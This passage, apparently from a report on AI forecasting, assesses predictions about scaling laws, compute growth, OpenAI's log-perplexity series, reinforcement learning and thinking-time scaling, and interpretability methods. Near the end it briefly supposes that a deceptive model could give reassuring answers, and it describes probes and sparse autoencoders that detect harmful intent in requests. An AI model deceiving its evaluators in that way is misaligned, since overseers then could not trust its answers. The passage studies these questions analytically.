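The scale of the experiments also mattered, since many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues point out that most of their own had more than 500 million. They also note that the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly at the largest compute budgets, and they suspect that their own formula may still recommend models that are too large.

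Developers expected too much from model size, but anyone who forecast from compute alone would have underestimated Chinchilla. It used the same compute as Gopher, so such a forecaster would have predicted no improvement. The Hypermind entrants had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the balanced split, about 20 tokens per parameter, minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more data because each answer then costs less, so the split isn't a forecast of what companies will build.

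### The compute trend that slowed

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. At that rate, compute grows about 11.5-fold a year.

That pace didn't last. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts growth at 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. The difference looks modest over one year and becomes enormous over five:

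- at 11.5 times a year, compute grows about 205,000-fold
- at 5 times a year, it grows 3,125-fold
- at 4 times a year, it grows 1,024-fold

Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend for five years would have overestimated compute by a factor of roughly 65 to 200. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Extending the same trend from there to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about 14 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used, while growth of 4 to 5 times a year gives a figure within a factor of two of that estimate.

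Growth in training compute fell below the trend almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* finds that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

Two unusual systems account for part of the error. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's programs for the board game Go, used most of their training compute to simulate games. Both appeared in 2017, near the end of OpenAI's data, and made the trend line steeper. Even with both excluded, Epoch AI estimates that growth in training compute slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. It suspects, though not confidently, that developers had started with experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, and that growth slowed once they had to build large dedicated clusters.

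A check on cost would have raised doubts about the trend in 2018. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so it considered absolute limits far away. But five years of growth at the trend rate would multiply compute by 205,000. Without cheaper chips, a run that used $5 million of hardware would grow to need about $1 trillion, the world's entire annual spending. Carey (2018), in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts two months later, warned that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable.

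OpenAI gave several reasons why the trend might continue, warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, and said only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would end soon. The 200-fold overshoot comes from treating the trend line as a forecast.

A sceptic who expected compute in notable AI systems to return to its pre-2012 pace, doubling about every two years, would have missed by even more. That pace implies 5.7-fold growth over five years, which was too low by a factor of about 180 to 550. Growth has remained fast since then. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

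A forecaster in mid-2020 could have done reasonably well if Epoch AI's later data had been available. Growth up to then was 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the largest. Rounding these rates to 3 and 7 and extending them over five years gives a range from about 240-fold to 17,000-fold, which is uncomfortably wide but contains the outcome.

### Why lower loss doesn't reveal which abilities will appear

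A forecaster who correctly predicts both compute and loss still faces the hardest step, which is predicting what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and nobody has a formula for deriving a list of abilities from that average.

Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, but a few are decisive, such as the key step in a proof. If one token in a thousand is a decisive step, and a new model gives the right one a probability of 50% where the old model gave 1%, the average loss falls by ln 50 divided by 1,000, or about 0.004. That is less than a tenth of the reduction from the first tenfold increase in compute in the worked example, yet the new model might solve problems that the old one almost never could. The same fall could come from tiny improvements on thousands of easy tokens, which no user would notice.

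Someone who knew the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla in advance could have predicted that Chinchilla would be better overall, but not on which tests. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of documents, and scored higher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%, contrary to what earlier research on larger models had suggested. The toxicity of its unprompted text hardly differed from Gopher's.

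*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. The comparison fits the MMLU results. Loss can rank models from the same developer fairly well but still poorly predict how much two of them will differ in practice.

### "Scale is all you need" and the wall

This distinction was missing from the public debate about scale for several years. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He also listed making models safer and more efficient as remaining work, so his claim wasn't purely about scale. But many people took the slogan literally and expected more data and chips to be enough for human-level AI.

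Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had argued the opposite two months earlier in *Deep learning is hitting a wall*. He reasonably pointed out that predicting words isn't the same as understanding, and that scaling laws are observed regularities that might stop holding. But the forecast in his title was badly timed, since GPT-4 came out a year later and scored 86% on MMLU, against 44% for GPT-3.

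In late 2024, the view that scaling had hit a wall became mainstream again. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reminded an audience that scaling laws aren't physical laws. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared that pure scaling had failed. His main example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but it still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Marcus expected extra thinking time to help for a while, mainly in mathematics and coding, but not to rescue the approach.

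GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released later that month, drew a muted response. The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 was worse. New Scientist took its modest gains as a sign of a slowdown, the New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objects that these articles compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas reviewers had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. The articles also relied on tests where GPT-4 had already scored close to the maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, where there was still much to improve, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. METR estimated at the time that the 50% time horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon therefore grew 33-fold from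 GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with the second increase taking somewhat less time.

These figures refute the claim that AI systems had stopped improving, but they don't show whether pretraining had stalled, because each score reflects both pretraining and everything the developer did afterwards. Separating the two required a record of the base models (the models as they are after pretraining alone), and no leading developer had published one.

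### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

OpenAI published such a record on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted the company's internal log-perplexity measurements for models from GPT-3.5 onward on the OpenAI website. The measurements use a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to the Hindustan Times.

Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. Pachocki gives about 0.76 for the model that started solving open mathematics problems.

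Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these numbers correspond to a typical probability for the correct next token:

| Point in the series | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
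| GPT-5.2 | Close to GPT-4 | About 40% | None given |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Original results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The flat stretch supports a narrow version of the wall claim. OpenAI's main models got little better at prediction from 2023 to late 2025, and Marcus and others were right to sense that something had changed. But the cause may have been that OpenAI did little to scale up pretraining for these models, rather than that scaling had stopped working. Mowshowitz reads the graph as placing GPT-4.5 about level with GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, and attributes GPT-4.5's score to its larger size. If so, a bigger pretraining run did lower the loss in early 2025. Users were still unimpressed, as one would expect given the weak link between loss and abilities.

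The broader claim that progress had hit a wall is wrong, because the time horizon grew 27-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 even though the loss hardly moved. Most of that growth came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The same evidence refutes the claim that scale alone would suffice, since nearly three years of progress at OpenAI came largely from other methods. The later drop in loss doesn't support that claim either, because Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investment in both research and compute, with a small contribution from AI systems. He doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute.

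A forecaster who only extended the series would have been wrong twice. In early 2023, after the drop from 0.99 to 0.91, they would have expected further quick gains, which didn't come. At the end of 2025, after almost three flat years, they would have concluded that pretraining was exhausted, just before the largest improvement in the series.

#### Pachocki's reading

Pachocki considers pretraining the main source of a model's intelligence. In his view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that a base model already has. His example is step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 could already use productively and which OpenAI then trained later models to do well. The flat years are consistent with this view, since developers would still have been drawing out what GPT-4's level of pretraining had made possible.

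He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Because his forecast doesn't define an outcome, almost any impressive result at 0.69 would seem to confirm it. Mowshowitz adds that loss and mathematical ability improved together in 2026, but many other things were improving too, so the correlation doesn't establish that lower loss caused the mathematical gains.

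Pachocki lists four limits of the measure himself:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its log-perplexity unchanged.
- Nobody knows the floor. As models approach it, he expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence.

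The unknown floor, the term E in the scaling law, matters most for forecasting. Without knowing it, forecasters can't tell whether a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would close a tenth of the remaining gap or most of it. That drop would close 38% of the gap if the floor were 0.60 and 75% if it were 0.68. Pachocki's expectation about small drops may be right, but it makes his theory harder to test, since both a large and a small fall in loss could count as major progress.

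#### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but considers it possible. He also notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have produced some of the flat stretch. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. If a model predicts the code exactly as well as before, the same total error is divided among fewer tokens, and its log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 1.01. If log-perplexity instead stayed at 0.91, the model would have improved even though the graph was flat. The 10% is invented, and the true effect on code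 may be much smaller.

The choice of text could instead distort the later drop. Models that train on more code will get better at predicting code, whether or not they improve elsewhere. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Test text can also leak into training data in some form, a risk that Hoffmann and colleagues noted when they compared Chinchilla's loss with Gopher's.

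Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its own base model, MAI-2, using OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer, and placed it near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second developer going well below GPT-4's level makes an error specific to OpenAI's training less likely, but there could still be a problem with the test text, which both companies used. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that developers report bits per byte, which divides the prediction error by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. Recalculating OpenAI's series that way, on several kinds of text, would show how much of the flat stretch and the later drop is real.

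## Reinforcement learning and thinking time: what was forecast and what they delivered

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning account for most of the progress that OpenAI's models made while their log-perplexity was flat. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast these two levers would raise mathematics scores. In 2025, two careful analyses warned that RL would soon become much harder to scale, yet overall progress kept roughly the same pace until at least mid-2026. It is much less clear whether RL was still responsible for that progress by then.

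### How the two levers work

A program can score a model's attempt at a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known one, and its attempt at a coding problem by running tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

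If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore works best on problems that the model solves some of the time, and developers need harder problems as the model improves.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also teaches a model to use more thinking time well, for example by checking a step and starting again if it is wrong. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) separates the effect of the training itself from the effect of longer reasoning for an early reasoning model. RL helped somewhat even when the model wrote the same number of tokens. Most of the gain came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer, which also made each answer far more expensive. It is therefore a mistake to credit the whole gain to training.

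### What each further gain costs

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, one against RL compute and the other against inference-time compute. The score rose in a nearly straight line on both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

Ord infers that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At the rate of improvement from RL, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A chart from the launch of o3, the next major model in the series, is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

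Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on pretraining and $10,000 on RL, and its model scores 20%. On Ord's estimate, each tenfold increase in RL spending adds 15 points.

| RL spending | Total training cost | Score | Extra cost of the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100.01 million | 20% | |
| $100,000 | $100.1 million | 35% | $90,000 |
| $1 million | $101 million | 50% | $900,000 |
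| $10 million | $110 million | 65% | $9 million |
| $100 million | $200 million | 80% | $90 million |

These five results form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the last 15 percentage points cost a thousand times as much as the first 15. The developer hardly notices the rising cost at first because RL is so cheap compared with pretraining. Raising the score from 50% to 65% increases the total cost by 9%, and raising it from 65% to 80% increases the total by 82%. Another tenfold increase in RL spending would multiply the total by 5.5, and the score would have little room left to rise.

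The developer could also get the last 15 points by giving the model about 3.2 times as much thinking time. If an answer originally costs 10 cents, this adds about 22 cents per answer, which comes to $90 million after roughly 420 million answers. A company serving more answers than that would save money by paying for the training instead.

The dollar figures are invented, and the slopes come from one competition and from charts without numbers. Ord notes that scores for some models and tests level off below 80%, or rise more slowly with extra thinking.

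### The acceleration of 2024

Optimists argued mainly from how little developers had spent on RL so far. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* noted that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on RL for its reasoning model R1, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining. It forecast much better results as developers scaled RL up. In January 2025 Dario Amodei similarly wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

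Forecasters were right to expect large gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024 and growth rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of about 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1. Only 17 models set a new record in that period, but the two-line fit beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

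DeepSeek built R1 on its existing model V3, so comparing the two is one of the cleaner ways to link the acceleration to reasoning. In Epoch AI's later figures, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is close to a year of progress at the earlier pace, and the scores' 90% intervals don't overlap. OpenAI's models also support the link. OpenAI scaled up pretraining for GPT-4.5, but the model scored 5 points below o1, which came out two months earlier. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, to the new reasoning method rather than to much more training compute.

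The dates fit less well. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, argues that the faster trend began in about February or March 2024, months before o1-preview came out in September, and includes several models without built-in reasoning. Epoch AI's own 90% interval for the bend ends on 19 August 2024, also before o1-preview. The early date may partly be an artefact of the fitting method, because the two lines have to meet and a sudden jump in September would therefore pull the bend earlier.

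Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. The separate lines did best on three of four measures, and they showed a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Epoch AI updated the analysis in September 2026 and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The two lines were already 4.7 points apart when o1-preview appeared, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

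But the other models also began improving faster, which their trend line doesn't show. According to the same data, the best of them gained only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024. Over the following year, up to GPT-4.5, they gained 11 points. Some of this could be an indirect effect of reasoning models, since developers can train an ordinary model on a reasoning model's answers, and Epoch AI suspects that xAI did so with Grok 3. The rest probably came from other improvements. Reasoning accounts for much of the 2024 acceleration, but the data don't justify attributing all of it to reasoning.

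The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their RL. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It had only about a year of earlier data, so the test for acceleration could have missed a real change.

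Forecasters both underestimated and overestimated progress during this period. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 23% at the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, but the score reached 53% a year before the deadline. The AI Digest respondents overestimated how well reasoning models would do on SWE-bench Verified.

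### Two warnings that RL would run short

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* examined how long RL compute could keep growing rapidly. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and released it four months after o1. Total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept rising tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and its growth would then have to slow to the same fourfold rate. Epoch AI said that progress in reasoning models might slow too.

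The first part of the forecast seems to have held up. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that it had spent as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit and estimates that RL used between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining. Company budgets also grew at about the pace Epoch AI had described. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

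The index doesn't clearly show the expected slowdown. It rose at about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Splitting the series at o3 instead gives about 18 points a year before and 13 after, which looks like a slowdown. There are so few record-setting models that the result depends on the choice of dividing point. No model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, but its score of 162.5 was still inside the 90% range that Epoch AI's trend gave for that date.

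Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives a later record of 174. It also lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, probably because Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026, so its 174 isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores. Still, the higher record gives no sign that progress stopped after the summer.

Epoch AI had also said that better data or algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. That caveat makes the forecast more reasonable and harder to prove wrong.

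Ord made a bolder forecast in October 2025. He estimated that each jump from one GPT generation to the next took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that matching such a jump with longer thinking would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, the same jump through RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

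Developers had already scaled up RL about a millionfold, which they could afford because they started from almost nothing. A second millionfold increase would multiply the whole training bill by a million. For Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres the size of the original, then run them on five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

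Nothing has clearly contradicted Ord on how much compute RL requires. Developers publish little about how much they use for it, and continued progress on the index doesn't show that they found a way to scale it further with less compute. He also expected future gains to depend on longer thinking, and hardware growth allowed for that. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If all of that growth had gone into longer thinking instead of serving more users, it would be worth about a 21-fold increase in RL compute by Ord's conversion.

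Ord may have been right about the lever he studied, but he also worried that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That was too pessimistic, at least for OpenAI, because he assumed that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall again within months, partly because of investment in compute.

Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicted in early 2026 that time horizons would probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of compute spending. By spring, the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, so it may remain unclear even after 2027 whether growth slowed as predicted.

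In April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised significant improvements in the short term and extremely significant ones in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. By mid-August, the highest score on the index had risen by less than a point, well within the measurement error. His forecast looks early by that measure, but it looks good in mathematics, where OpenAI claimed a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September.

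### New abilities or old ones?

How far RL can go depends partly on whether it teaches a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

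pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The models trained with RL beat their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when given many. This pattern held across several model families and RL methods, and on mathematics, coding and visual problems.

A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average score from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the RL model averages 50%.

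The training method makes such a loss plausible. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a success. The model therefore seldom learns from that problem, and training on easier problems may push it away from the unusual approach that would have worked.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could already produce the reasoning that the RL model used. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

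Results at high values of k are imperfect evidence, because a model can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the coding results, since a program that passes a good set of tests is hard to write by accident.

Researchers at Nvidia replied later in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon, and trained a small model for longer on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. ProRL ran for roughly 2,100 training steps, based on Khatri and colleagues' statement that their own run of 7,400 steps was 3.5 times as long. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*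 (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do, in this case by using a curriculum, or planned order of training problems.

Both sides could be right about their own experiments. A short training run on narrow problems may mostly strengthen existing skills, while a long and varied run may combine them into new ones. The test also can't fully distinguish a new ability from a very rare one. A base model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so it would usually appear to lack the ability.

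If the first view is right, gains from RL will fade once a model reliably does what its base model could do with many tries, until better pretraining raises the limit. This is close to Pachocki's view that RL mostly draws out what pretraining put there. The gains before then can still be very large, because most users ask once and don't have a program that picks the one right answer out of 256.

### Predicting a large RL run from a small one

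For pretraining, developers could fit a formula to small runs and predict a large one. Khatri and colleagues tried to do the same for RL, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Their formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of training, after C units of RL compute.
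- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B is the efficiency exponent. A higher B means a steeper rise.

With B equal to 1, a model makes half of its possible gain when compute reaches M, 75% at three times M and 90% at nine times M. With B equal to 2, it reaches 90% at three times M. The gain follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It starts slowly, climbs and then levels off.

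In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model. They then continued the run to 100,000 hours, and the success rate closely followed the prediction. On a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours, and it predicted the results well up to 45,000. These tests covered compute increases of only 2 and 2.8 times, while the forecasts by Epoch AI and Ord concerned increases of ten times or far more.

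A different curve can fit and predict just as well over such short distances. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and both fitted the data almost perfectly. Both also gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics, though predictions in coding and planning were more scattered. Performance usually levels off only late in training, after most researchers have run out of compute.

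Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a true ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1. If a straight line matches the S-curve's slope at 40%, halfway up, the two differ by only 0.3 points at twice the compute. They differ by 7 points at ten times the compute, and at a hundred times the S-curve gives 60% while the line gives 86%. An excellent fit to today's results therefore gives a forecaster very little evidence about which of these to expect.

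Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one recipe, with the model and training data held fixed. Khatri and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Small rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model had been distorting the updates. A forecaster who took 52% as the limit of RL would therefore have been wrong. Many other popular changes, such as reordering the training problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

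Forecasts that extend a method's early lead can also be too high, because some methods that looked best on a small budget fell behind on a large one. Predictions worked best for stable training recipes. Some of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to earlier data would not have predicted.

A better starting model also helps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover this work, notes that the larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute and then surpassed it. A forecast based only on RL compute would miss that gain.

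### How much thinking time a test allows

Inference-time compute makes progress harder to measure, because a model's score depends on how long the tester lets it work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

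In the main experiment, each model got 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When its working memory filled up, software replaced the older material with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one version it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only a neutral acknowledgement.

Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath, on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Other benchmarks gained less from a larger budget, although allowing models to resubmit improved scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. With a large budget, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks. A series of tests with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress, and may understate it more with each generation.

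How a model uses its budget also matters. Dividing it among several shorter attempts worked best on medical questions and Humanity's Last Exam, where each answer stands alone, and worst on tasks such as software repair, where the model has to build on its earlier steps in the same environment.

Some of these scores are higher than a user should expect. Feedback on whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, but people with a new problem rarely have such a reliable way to check answers. The mathematics results also rest on only 12 FrontierMath problems, so solving one more raises the score by over 8 percentage points.

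A forecast of a benchmark score is incomplete unless it states the token budget. If a model scores 40% with a million tokens and 60% with ten million, a forecast of 50% was too high for the smaller budget and too low for the larger one. Testing both generations of a model on a fixed small budget understates progress. Comparing last year's model on the small budget with this year's on the large one overstates it, because extra thinking time is counted as an improvement in the model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing both generations over the same wide range of budgets.

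## Single safety techniques: what was expected and what was found

Forecasts about safety techniques are harder to score than forecasts of test results because few of them give a number and a date. One exception is the 2021 contest question on adversarial robustness, where the result was slightly below the forecast. Most of the rest are company goals, research plans and hopes for a particular method. Several of those hopes were too high. But one very simple technique did better than the researchers who tested it had expected, and in 2026 AI systems reduced each of ten common failures in small models.

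### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model works internally. It matters for safety because a deceptive model could give reassuring answers, so a model's answers alone are poor evidence that it is safe. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

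Amodei also makes a more cautious forecast in the essay, saying he would bet strongly that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). The 2027 date is a target, and he worried that very powerful AI might arrive before the tools were ready. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported the goal accurately, but the headline describes something far more ambitious than detecting most problems.

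Amodei had some evidence for optimism. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that matches a concept people can recognise. In a separate exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. But Anthropic believes that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features may cover only 3% of them or less.

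The 2027 goal will be hard to score because Amodei didn't define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". A fair test would run the tools on models with known flaws and on models without flaws, then count the flaws found and the false alarms.

#### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

Anthropic found those features with a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single number seldom stands for one concept, because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites each list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

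x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x closely while using as few patterns as possible, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given x. They then look at which texts activate a pattern to work out what concept it might represent.

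A linear probe is much simpler than an autoencoder. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and fit one weight to each activation. The weighted sum is the probe's score, and a high score means the property is probably present. A probe detects only the property it was trained on, whereas an autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it could in principle reveal a problem that nobody was looking for.

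In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of how well the two methods detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test examples included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful.

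The autoencoder was expected to do better on the unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

The probe easily outperformed the detectors built from autoencoder patterns. Its AUROC on the unfamiliar requests was 0.999, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used a single autoencoder pattern couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 patterns could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

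Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder discarded information that was needed for the task.

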